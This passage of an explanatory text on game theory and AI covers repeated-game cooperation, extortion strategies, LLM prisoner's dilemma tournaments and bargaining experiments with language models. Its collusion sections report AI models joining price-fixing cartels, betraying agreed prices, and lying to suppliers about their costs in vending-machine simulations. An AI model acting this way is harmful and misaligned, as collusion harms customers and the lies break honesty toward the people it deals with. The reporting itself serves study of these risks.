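| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 are due to sampling error. The two newer models exploited an opponent's strategy almost perfectly when they knew it. Their scores against hidden strategies are hard to interpret, because a sound player that ignores its opponent also scores well above 0 on this scale.

Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had little chance to learn an opponent's habits. Reasoning about hidden cards and later moves was associated with winning more in the games that called for it, but reasoning about the opponent was not. The results agree with Zhang and Sarkar's finding that models are much better at responding to a type of opponent than at identifying it. The experiment does not show whether a model could find a weakness over hundreds of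 deals, as the Go attackers did.

### Changing what the other player believes

Outside card games, a player can often talk to the others. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Persuasion is a different skill from exploiting a fixed mistake. A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays paper against an opponent who favors rock takes that habit as given, while a persuader tries to change what the other person believes or wants. The persuaded person need not be making a mistake. If a canvasser truthfully tells a donor that a charity is effective, the donor may be glad to have given, in which case both sides have gained and a game theorist would not call this exploitation.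 If the canvasser lied about the charity, the lie has led the donor to make a choice that serves the donor's goals badly.

Persuasion also depends on the listener having a reason to listen. In rock-paper-scissors, a rational player ignores an opponent who announces rock, however eloquently, because the opponent would say so whenever being believed would help. A player who does not trust itself to ignore the announcement can choose its move by rolling a die. People who talk to a canvasser or a debater usually expect to learn something, and they cannot protect themselves by choosing at random. They can refuse to talk, but then they miss anything true and useful the other side would have told them.

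## Repeated dealings and cooperation

Players who expect to meet again can reward or punish each other for past behavior, so even players who care only about their own payoffs may treat each other well. For example, a canvasser who lies to a donor may win one donation, but a donor who finds out will not give again. Backward induction removes the incentive to cooperate in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that cooperation becomes feasible when the players don't know how many rounds there will be.

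### How punishment sustains cooperation

Suppose that after every round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability δ (delta) of another round. Both players use *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. A player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round that takes place, for an expected total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now earns 5 in this round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

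3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. At δ = 0.25, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3.

The same calculation applies to a game that never ends if the players value later payoffs less than present ones. Economists call δ the *discount factor*. It measures how much a payoff one round later is worth relative to the same payoff now. A low δ can mean that a player is impatient or that the relationship will probably end soon.

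A player can always defect, so no punishment can hold it below 1 a round. Grim trigger is therefore the harshest possible threat, and if δ is below 0.5, no strategy can sustain steady mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly, so it requires more patience. A player who defects once against it and then cooperates again earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 twice, which is unprofitable only if δ is at least 2/3.

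Harsh punishment lowers payoffs when players make mistakes. If one of two grim-trigger players defects by accident, both end up defecting forever and earning 1 a round. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting after such a mistake, and average 2.5 each a round until one of them makes another mistake or forgives.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the main result about repeated games the *folk theorem* because they knew it long before anyone published it. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* summarises the encouraging part, that repeated interaction can establish cooperation through reciprocal strategies, but the theorem also covers many other outcomes. Any average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of moves can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the players are patient enough and each gets more than it could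 guarantee itself if the others tried to hold its payoff down.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1, so an average of 3 each can be sustained in equilibrium. A very unequal arrangement can be too. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates in only two rounds out of five, the first averages 1.2 and the second 4.2. The first player accepts this because defecting would lead to permanent defection by both and an average of 1. Permanent defection from the start is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

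The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't predict that players will cooperate. Two patient players of unlimited intelligence could settle on equal shares, exploitation of one by the other, or endless mutual punishment, with each playing a best response to the other. As in the game of chicken, the payoffs alone don't determine which outcome they reach.

### Imitating an irrational cooperator

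David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that rational players may cooperate for a long time even when they know which round will be the last. A small chance that one of them is irrational in a way that favors cooperation is enough. The earlier ten-round calculation showed why a player might cooperate with someone who could be a conditional cooperator. Kreps and his colleagues added that a rational partner will then want to appear to be a conditional cooperator.

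Suppose that Ann is rational and Ben knows it. Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben is rational and a 50% chance that he plays grim trigger by temperament, whatever the round. If a rational Ben defects in round 8, he earns 5 but reveals that he is rational, and then earns 1 in each of the last two rounds, for a total of 7. If he cooperates in round 8 and defects in round 9, he earns 3, 5 and 1, for a total of 9, so he does not defect in round 8.

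Ann can work this out, but she still cooperates in round 9. Cooperating then and defecting in round 10 earns her 8 points against a grim-trigger Ben and 1 against a rational one, an average of 4.5. Defecting in both rounds would earn her 6 or 2, an average of 4. Both players therefore cooperate through round 8. A rational Ben finishes with 30 points and Ann with 25, whereas they would earn 10 each if she were sure he was rational.

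If Ann thinks Ben is less likely to be a grim-trigger player, a rational Ben starts to randomise earlier. Each round in which he still cooperates then makes her think it more likely that he is one. Kreps and his colleagues, whose irrational player used tit-for-tat, proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the initial probability of irrationality but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, even a tiny probability therefore produces cooperation most of the time.

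An AI that everybody knew to be perfectly rational could not build this reputation, and in a game with a known end it would do worse for that. (A reputation for stubbornness can help a player in bargaining in much the same way.)

### Extortion

Ann and Ben both gain from Ben's reputation, but a player can also use repetition to take most of the gains. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the endless prisoner's dilemma that fix how the two players' long-run payoffs relate, whatever the partner does. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* places them among *memory-one* strategies, which depend only on the previous round. An *extortionate* strategy ensures that

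extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1)

where χ (chi) is at least 1 and the 1s are the payoff for mutual defection. With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as its partner does.

One strategy that achieves this cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only its partner defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after both defected. Its results against three simple partners follow.

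| Partner's behaviour | Partner's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The partner scores highest by always cooperating, although the extortioner then scores nearly twice as much. A partner that adopts whatever gives it the highest score will therefore learn to give in. A partner that refuses can limit the extortioner's score to 1, and two extortioners playing each other also score 1 each. *Outlearning extortioners* examines "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner that learns will score higher by playing fairly.

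People often refuse to cooperate fully with extortionate players. In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had human subjects play against extortionate and generous computer strategies. The extortionate strategies outscored their human partners, but the subjects punished them by withholding full cooperation, even though this lowered their own scores. The subjects cooperated more with the generous strategies, so those strategies earned more than the extortionate ones.

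*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found the reverse in a longer experiment in which the subjects knew they were playing a computer. After some learning, they cooperated about as much with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with an average payoff above that for mutual cooperation. The subjects probably saw little point in punishing a program that would not feel ashamed or change its behaviour. An AI that people regard as a fixed program might therefore extort them more successfully than another person could. It would lose this advantage if people thought their resistance might change its behaviour, or if they used a program of their own to resist it.

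### Seven tournaments

In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of this kind with language models among the players. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each. Most tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten standard strategies and two models. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored above the average could gain copies at the expense of the others.

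The prompt included an instruction to maximise total score and the probability that the match would end after any round. That probability was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, so the discount factor was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Trigger strategies can sustain steady cooperation at 0.9 and 0.75 but not at 0.25. The table compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024.

| Chance of ending each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini, after being exploited | GPT-4o mini, after being exploited |
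|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 0% | 16.7% |

Unlike GPT-4o mini, Gemini responded to the shorter horizon as the theory recommends. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 per cent chance of the match ending but still cooperated to build trust. It usually retaliated when it had the chance, but most matches in that tournament ended after one round. It died out after two phases, and by the end only Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection remained.

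Gemini won, but the surviving players scored poorly. Over the whole tournament, Gemini averaged 2.207 points a move and GPT-4o mini 2.171. GPT-4o mini disappeared while there were still cooperators to play against, whereas Gemini's average must also include the later phases, when almost everyone defected and scored 1. The scoring rewarded players for doing better than the others, but a population of defectors scores a third of what a population of cooperators would.

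A final tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, another 2024 model. After being exploited, Claude cooperated again 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9.1 per cent for Gemini. Each model started with four copies, and Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. A program that inferred its opponent's strategy by Bayes' rule tied with Gemini for first place.

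Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that each company's models have a distinctive strategic "fingerprint". The models did behave differently under identical prompts, but the differences may be specific to a generation of models rather than to a company. In Affonso's later experiments, OpenAI's small models went from cooperating about half the time to almost never cooperating.

The evolutionary results are weaker evidence than the cooperation rates, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once and rounded the number of copies of each strategy. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above the average to gain a third, or about 13 per cent below it to lose one. In one tournament with a 25 per cent chance of ending, the population did not change at all. They call this condition an "equilibrium sweet spot", but the differences in score may have been too small to change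 the rounded numbers.

The written reasons are also weaker evidence of how the models decided than they seem. Gemini mentioned the length of the game more often than GPT-4o mini did, and its behaviour depended more on that length. Its reasoning may have guided its choices, but a model could also produce a suitable explanation for a choice it would have made anyway.

### Cooperation against customers

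Two shops that sell the same product face a prisoner's dilemma if each earns most by undercutting the other, but both earn more when both charge high prices than when both charge low ones. Cooperating means keeping prices high, and the shops can punish undercutting with a price war. Economists call this cooperation *collusion*. Customers pay for it, but their payoffs aren't included in the shops' payoff table. Most countries prohibit agreements to fix prices, but firms that keep prices high without communicating are much harder to prosecute.

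Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can end up with such prices. Their programs used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation, usually chooses the most profitable one and occasionally tries others. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. After hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds, they typically charged well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both returned to the high price over several rounds. This resembles a trigger strategy with a limited punishment. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that the stability of such prices depends on timing and on what the programs can observe.

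High prices alone don't prove that the programs have learned to punish undercutting. In 2023, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that apparent collusion could come from too little experimentation. If two programs happen to be charging high prices when they stop experimenting, neither will discover that undercutting would be more profitable. One can tell the two cases apart by holding one program's strategy fixed and working out the other's best response. If undercutting is profitable even after any retaliation, the high price is a shared mistake that a more capable program would abandon. But if retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, a more capable program has a reason to keep the price high.

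Language models don't need long training to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices in a market much like Calvano's, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level, at the customers' expense. The models' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. In theory, this kind of reasoning sustains cooperation.

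The amount of collusion also depended on seemingly innocuous phrases in the prompt. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. A rational seller would already know this, so the reminder should not have changed its price. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also links models' cooperation to the scale of the payoffs, although multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change any best response. Such effects suggest that models pick up habits of pricing and cooperation from their prompts and training, but the high prices harm customers just as much.

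Agents can also collude on things other than prices. *Institutional AI* describes earlier work in which language models with lasting memory each ran a firm that sold several products. The models divided the market by specialising, again without communicating. The paper also describes Affonso's finding that online platforms and sellers can independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. Here the third party is whoever relies on the assistant.

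### Pricing software in real markets

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices. Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it.

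Better demand estimates alone would not easily explain this pattern, because a station without competitors would then have profited too. It is consistent with the software weakening competition. But the researchers could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether it had learned to punish price cuts or whether its designers had built in a rule for matching competitors' prices.

Pricing programs are also common on Amazon, according to research cited in *Institutional AI*, so many sellers there compete mainly with other sellers' programs. Leon Musolff found that some of these programs regularly raise their price to get competitors to raise theirs, and undercutting then gradually brings prices back down. Any strategic skill behind these rules came from the people who chose them.

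### Vending machine cartels

The clearest recent cases of deliberate collusion by AI come from Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier Claude models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate.

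The July games involved Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In one episode, quoted from TechCrunch by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out within a couple of days. Once the others had agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke more truces than either of the other models. It also reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate American competition law, but later returned to similar schemes.

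Whether the one-cent betrayal was a good choice depends on how long the agreement would otherwise have lasted. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day from the cheapest machine and divide evenly between machines with equal prices. If the agreement ends after two days, a model that honours it earns $13.00. A model that undercuts on the first day earns $19.20, even if it sells nothing on the second. If the agreement could continue indefinitely and a betrayal would start a price war that ended everyone's profits, honouring it would be better once the discount factor exceeded about 0.66. The simulation lasts a year, so a durable cartel could have been worth far more than the betrayal. But GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to rely on two rivals with the same incentive to undercut, and no price war could punish undercutting on the last day.

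The models in these games discussed prices openly, reached agreements and sometimes planned to break them, so their collusion can't have arisen by accident from too little experimentation. But capable models don't inevitably collude. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Opus 5.5 played different opponents, neither of which colluded, but a lack of opportunity probably doesn't explain its refusals, since it kept considering the idea.

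Opus 5.5 also made less money than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone, averaging $9,235 against $11,182. Its refusal to collude can't explain this gap, because a model running a machine alone has nobody to collude with. In the September Arena games, GPT-6 Sol won three of four and averaged $10,530 without joining a cartel, while Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each averaged about $8,000. All three models deceived their suppliers. Although Opus 5.5 had rejected a cartel, it told one new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

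## Bargaining when both sides know what is at stake

The supplier that matched Opus 5.5's invented price could not check what the model was really paying. If the supplier had known, the lie would not have worked, but the two would still have had to agree on a price. Even when neither side can hide anything, each wants a different deal, and both lose if they fail to agree.

### What each side has without a deal

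The *surplus* is the total gain from a deal relative to the *disagreement point*, the pair of payoffs the players get while they have not agreed. An *outside option* is what a player can get by walking away for good. If a striking worker has a job offer elsewhere, that offer is an outside option, while strike pay is the worker's payoff at the disagreement point.

Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree how to divide it. Without an agreement Ann gets nothing and Ben gets $20, so the surplus is $80. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two highly rational bargainers should expect if they were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences. In modern terms, he required the settlement to meet four conditions:

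- *Efficiency*: no other available deal is better for both.
- *Symmetry*: if the situation is the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- *Scale*: multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the deal.
- *Independence*: if the players would choose a certain deal from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

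Only one rule meets all four. If *u* stands for a player's payoff from the deal and *d* for its payoff from disagreement, the players choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

If Ann receives *x* dollars, the product is *x*(80 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 40. Ann gets $40 and Ben gets $60, so each is $40 better off than without a deal. Ben's $20 fallback gets him $10 more than an even split would.

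The proof rescales the payoffs so that disagreement is worth 0 to each player and the deal with the highest product is worth 1 to each. No other deal can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and otherwise the deal worth 1 to each would have a product above 1, the maximum. The real set of deals therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set of deals whose payoffs add up to at most 2. The deal worth 1 to each is the only efficient and symmetric choice from the larger set, so by independence the players must choose it from the real set too.

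Nash's rule favours players who don't mind risk. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100 and neither has a fallback. Ann values every dollar equally, while Ben's payoff is the square root of his dollars, so a sure $25 is as good to him as an even chance of $100. The product of their payoffs is largest when Ben gets $33.33 and Ann gets $66.67. An AI system that valued every dollar equally would have the same advantage over a cautious person, provided that both accepted the rule.

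### The disputed condition

Critics mostly object to independence. Suppose again that neither player has a fallback and both value every dollar equally, but a legal limit prevents Ben from receiving more than $50. Nash's rule gives each player $50 without the limit. It gives the same split with the limit, because that deal is still available, even though the most Ben could get has halved and Ann could still get $100.

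Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's four axioms, independence, with *monotonicity* and derived a different solution. Monotonicity requires that Ben not end up with less if new deals raise the most he could get at every level of Ann's payoff without changing the most Ann could get. Under their solution, each player gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. With the limit in place, that fraction is two-thirds, so Ann gets $66.67 and Ben gets $33.33.

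A defender of Nash can reply that the limit only rules out deals that nobody was going to make. Both positions are reasonable but incompatible. If Ann's AI agent insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky share and Ben's insists on the Nash share, the two demands total $116.67 and both sides get nothing.

### Taking turns

Nash's conditions describe the settlement but not how the players reach it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses a game in which two players take turns to propose a division. If the other player accepts, the game ends. If not, that player makes the next proposal in the following round. Each player discounts later payoffs, so a given share is worth less to them the later they agree.

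Suppose Ann and Ben take turns proposing how to divide 100 before a deadline. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, and Ann makes the last proposal. She can keep all 100, because Ben gets nothing by refusing. One round earlier, Ben must offer her 90, since waiting for 100 is worth that much to her, and he keeps 10. In the round before that, Ann must offer him 9, and she keeps 91. Going back further, Ben keeps 18.1 when he proposes, then Ann keeps 83.7. As the deadline gets further away, it matters less who makes the last proposal, and the first proposer's share approaches 52.6.

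Rubinstein's game has no deadline, but the answer is the same. If a proposer can always expect to get *x*, the responder will accept 0.9*x* now instead of waiting to propose. The proposer therefore keeps *x* = 100 − 0.9*x*, which gives 52.6. More generally, if the first proposer's discount factor is δ₁ and the other player's is δ₂, the first proposer's share is

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the more patient player gets 69.0 by proposing first, while the less patient player gets only 34.5 by doing so. In this example, patience matters far more than the first move.

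*Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) explains why the result is unique. Any division can be a Nash equilibrium if each player plans to refuse anything less than its share. But suppose Ben insists on 50 and Ann offers 49. Waiting a round for 50 is worth 45 to him, so he would do better to accept. Rubinstein therefore required the players' strategies to be best responses to each other from every position, including those they never expect to reach. Only one division meets this requirement, which is called *subgame perfection*.

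Two rational players should therefore agree at once, but this conclusion depends on narrow assumptions. Ray shows that with three players and a common discount factor above one-half, any division can again be an equilibrium, and some equilibria waste part of the surplus. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that two rational, fully informed players may also delay agreement if their payoffs during the talks depend on another game they are playing, as when two firms fight a price war while they negotiate.

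Rubinstein's game also shows why outside options and disagreement payoffs need separate treatment. As the first responder, Ben gets 47.4 when both discount factors are 0.9. Being able to leave for 30 doesn't help him, because Ann knows he would rather stay. If he could leave for 60, she would have to offer him 60. If he were instead sure of 30 only for as long as they disagreed, Nash's rule would give him 65. Similarly, strike pay can raise a worker's settlement, while another job offer helps only if it beats what the worker would get anyway.

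### What patience would mean for an AI system

An AI system's patience in a negotiation, represented by its discount factor, depends on the payoffs at stake. An AI agent selling strawberries for a farmer has to hurry because the strawberries will rot, even though the agent itself doesn't get tired or hungry. A system with goals of its own might be patient if it expected to pursue them for decades, and impatient if it expected its developer to replace it within months.

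Exchanging offers quickly removes the advantage of going first, but not the advantage of being more patient. Suppose the discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9 apply per day, but two AI agents can exchange thousands of offers a day. Waiting one round then barely reduces the value of a deal to either side, and the more patient side gets about 67 of the 100 regardless of who makes the first offer.

Negotiating may also cost the same amount each round, however much is at stake. Rubinstein showed that the side with the lower cost then gets everything if it goes first. Suppose a round costs a person 2 in lost time and an AI agent 1 in computing. If the AI opens, it gets all 100, and if the person opens, the person gets 1. Such a lopsided result depends on both sides reasoning perfectly and on the person being willing to accept nothing. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave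 its subjects unequal discount factors, found that fairness and learning also affected the outcome. (The patient side must also be able to show that it is patient, which is difficult when bargainers can hide what they would accept.)

### One offer, take it or leave it

In the single-round *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a share of a sum of money, and the responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest one. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports that people typically offer about 40 per cent and that responders often reject offers below 20 per cent.

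Generous offers don't require generous proposers. Suppose a proposer is dividing 100 and expects the following:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Kept if accepted | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 90 | 18 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 70 | 49 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

A proposer who cares only about its own money offers 40. The responder gets 40 because the proposer expects people to turn down less. If the proposer knew that this responder would accept anything, it would offer 1. A known readiness to reject bad offers is therefore valuable, and it costs nothing as long as nobody tests it. Nor is rejecting a mistake for a responder whose payoffs include a dislike of unfair treatment. (A responder could get the same protection by binding itself to reject.)

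In the *dictator game*, the receiver must take whatever the proposer gives, so there is no threat of rejection. A self-interested proposer gives nothing, so comparing the two games can separate generosity from fear of rejection.

### Ten language models divide rupees

Polachek and colleagues had ten language models, released between 2023 and 2025, propose divisions in both games. They copied the instructions from a 2011 experiment in north-east India, in which the stakes ranged from 20 rupees (under two hours' wages) to 20,000 rupees (about 1,600 hours' wages). As the stakes rose, the average human offer fell from 24 to 12 per cent, and responders became less likely to reject low offers. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and asked each model 150 times per condition. The table shows results for seven of the models, averaged over the four original stakes.

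| Model | Given in dictator game | Offered in ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |

People offered 19 per cent on average in the ultimatum game. (The model identifiers that Polachek and colleagues list suggest that "GPT-5.1" was really GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Opus 4.5.)

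Five of the ten models gave away more when the other player could not refuse than in the ultimatum game, where the other player could. This makes no strategic sense. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models did not understand the difference between the games, but the prompts could also explain the result. Both prompts included advice to give as little as possible. The ultimatum prompt also included a long argument that a money-maximising responder would accept any positive offer. A model that followed this advice would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the rules.

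The prompt's wording mattered. Every prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. The researchers' regressions estimated that repeating this instruction near the end raised ultimatum offers by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Opus 4.1, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by about 7. In one published example of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 recalled that people often reject offers below 20 per cent, noted that the instructions favoured an offer of 1 rupee out of 20, changed its mind repeatedly and settled on 5, although its most common offer was 1.

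Only Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, as people did, but its offers fell from 6 per cent to nothing. A responder who is offered nothing has no reason to accept. The other models' offers are harder to judge because no responder accepted or rejected them and no money changed hands.

In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested language models as both proposers and responders. Proposers gave up a large share of the total payoff, especially when told that the responder was human, and some offered more than half. In their reasoning, the models attributed the most generous offers to the risk of rejection. If a responder is sure to accept half, offering more only costs the proposer money, so these models probably expected people to be more likely to reject offers than they are.

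### People against GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka bargain for real money. Each played ten rounds of a game in which two players took turns proposing how to divide 100 points, for up to three stages. The first proposer's discount factor was 0.6 and the other player's was 0.4. A third of the participants played each other, and the rest played GPT-5.4, which was told the rules and asked to earn as many points as possible.

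Reasoning backward from the last stage predicts the opening offer. In the third stage, the first proposer could take all 100 points, so in the second stage the other player must offer 60. The 40 points the other player would keep are worth 16 after discounting, so the first proposer should open by offering 16 and keeping 84.

Almost nobody did. People offered an average of 41.7 points to each other and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. The model opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games. When Fu and colleagues separately asked it to explain such offers, it sometimes wrote that the responder should accept 17, but that it was offering 40 to make acceptance attractive. Evidently, it could do the backward reasoning but did not rely on people doing it too.

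GPT-5.4 was less consistent as a responder. When it rejected an opening offer, it usually proposed to give the other player 60 and keep 40, a deal worth 16 points to it. It therefore often turned down 24 or 30 points to ask for 16. Of its 41 rejections in the experiment, 40 left it with fewer points than accepting would have, even if the other player accepted its counteroffer.

Fu and colleagues also measured how often the model accepted each possible offer, in 100 trials per offer. If a rejection leads to the usual counteroffer, the human proposer gets 60 points one stage later, discounted to 36. The expected payoffs are then as follows.

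| Opening offer | GPT-5.4 accepts | Proposer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |

A proposer who made the equilibrium offer of 16 would earn little more than 36, because the model very rarely accepts offers that low. People's average offer of 38.2 was close to the best response. Against a responder known to accept anything above 16, the best offer would have been 17, so by rejecting profitable offers, GPT-5.4 could more than double what a well-informed opponent offers it. The model can't have been deliberately building a reputation, since it had no memory of earlier rounds. Its rejections also can't explain all of the generosity it received, because people offered each other even more.

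People were about as willing to accept less than half from GPT-5.4 as from another person, with acceptance rates of 86 and 85 per cent. Acceptance rose to 98 per cent when the AI's points could determine another participant's pay, which meant that rejecting the offer could hurt a person. Companies that use AI negotiators might benefit from the same reluctance to reject offers if customers think of the people behind the AI.

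Each condition had only 26 participants, mostly students, and the discount factors strongly favoured whoever went first. About 88 per cent of games ended with the first offer, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer negotiations. GPT-5.4 received no advice on how to bargain, whereas a company would probably tune its negotiator. A tuned version might stop rejecting offers of 30 points and then asking for 16, but once people learned that it accepted low offers, they would have less reason to offer it 38.

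## Bargaining when each side hides what it would accept

The students in Osaka and GPT-5.4 knew how many points they were dividing and what a delay would cost each side. Most bargainers know less. A person selling a used bicycle cannot tell how much the buyer would pay, and the buyer cannot tell how little the seller would take. These two limits are their *reservation prices*. Each side gains by misstating its own: the buyer wants to seem less keen than she is, and the seller more reluctant. When both do this, they sometimes miss a sale that would have benefited them both. (Some political scientists explain wars in the same way.)

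### Two sealed prices

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple version of this problem in 1983. The buyer and the seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose that each reservation price could be anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely, and that neither gives any clue to the other. If *b* is the buyer's reservation price and *s* is the seller's, the following strategies form an equilibrium:

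buyer's offer = (2/3)*b* + 8.33

seller's asking price = (2/3)*s* + 25

A buyer who would pay up to $60 therefore offers $48.33, and a seller who would accept $40 asks for $51.67. They don't trade, although any price between $40 and $60 would have left both better off.

The buyer could have had the bicycle by honestly offering $60, but she must choose her offer before she knows the asking price. Offering $60 would succeed 52.5 per cent of the time and save her an average of $8.75 when it did, for an expected gain of $4.59. Offering $48.33 would succeed only 35 per cent of the time but save her an average of $17.50 when it did, for an expected gain of $6.13. The lower offer is therefore the better choice, even though it means losing some good deals.

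With both sides bidding this way, they trade only if the buyer's reservation price exceeds the seller's by at least $25, a quarter of the range. They complete 56 per cent of the sales that would benefit both, but get about 84 per cent of the possible gain, because the sales they miss are the ones with the least to gain. Their combined gain in equilibrium averages $14.06 per meeting, counting the meetings in which no sale is worthwhile, compared with $16.67 if they made every worthwhile sale.

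Two honest traders, who each name their true reservation price, would gain $8.33 each on average, compared with $7.03 each in the equilibrium. But a buyer who knew that the seller was honest could bid two-thirds of her reservation price, which would earn her $11.11 on average and leave the seller $3.70. An honest buyer who met a seller using the equilibrium strategy would average only $5.27, less than the $7.03 she would get by using the equilibrium strategy herself. As with silence in the prisoner's dilemma, each side can gain by abandoning honesty, but both are worse off when both abandon it.

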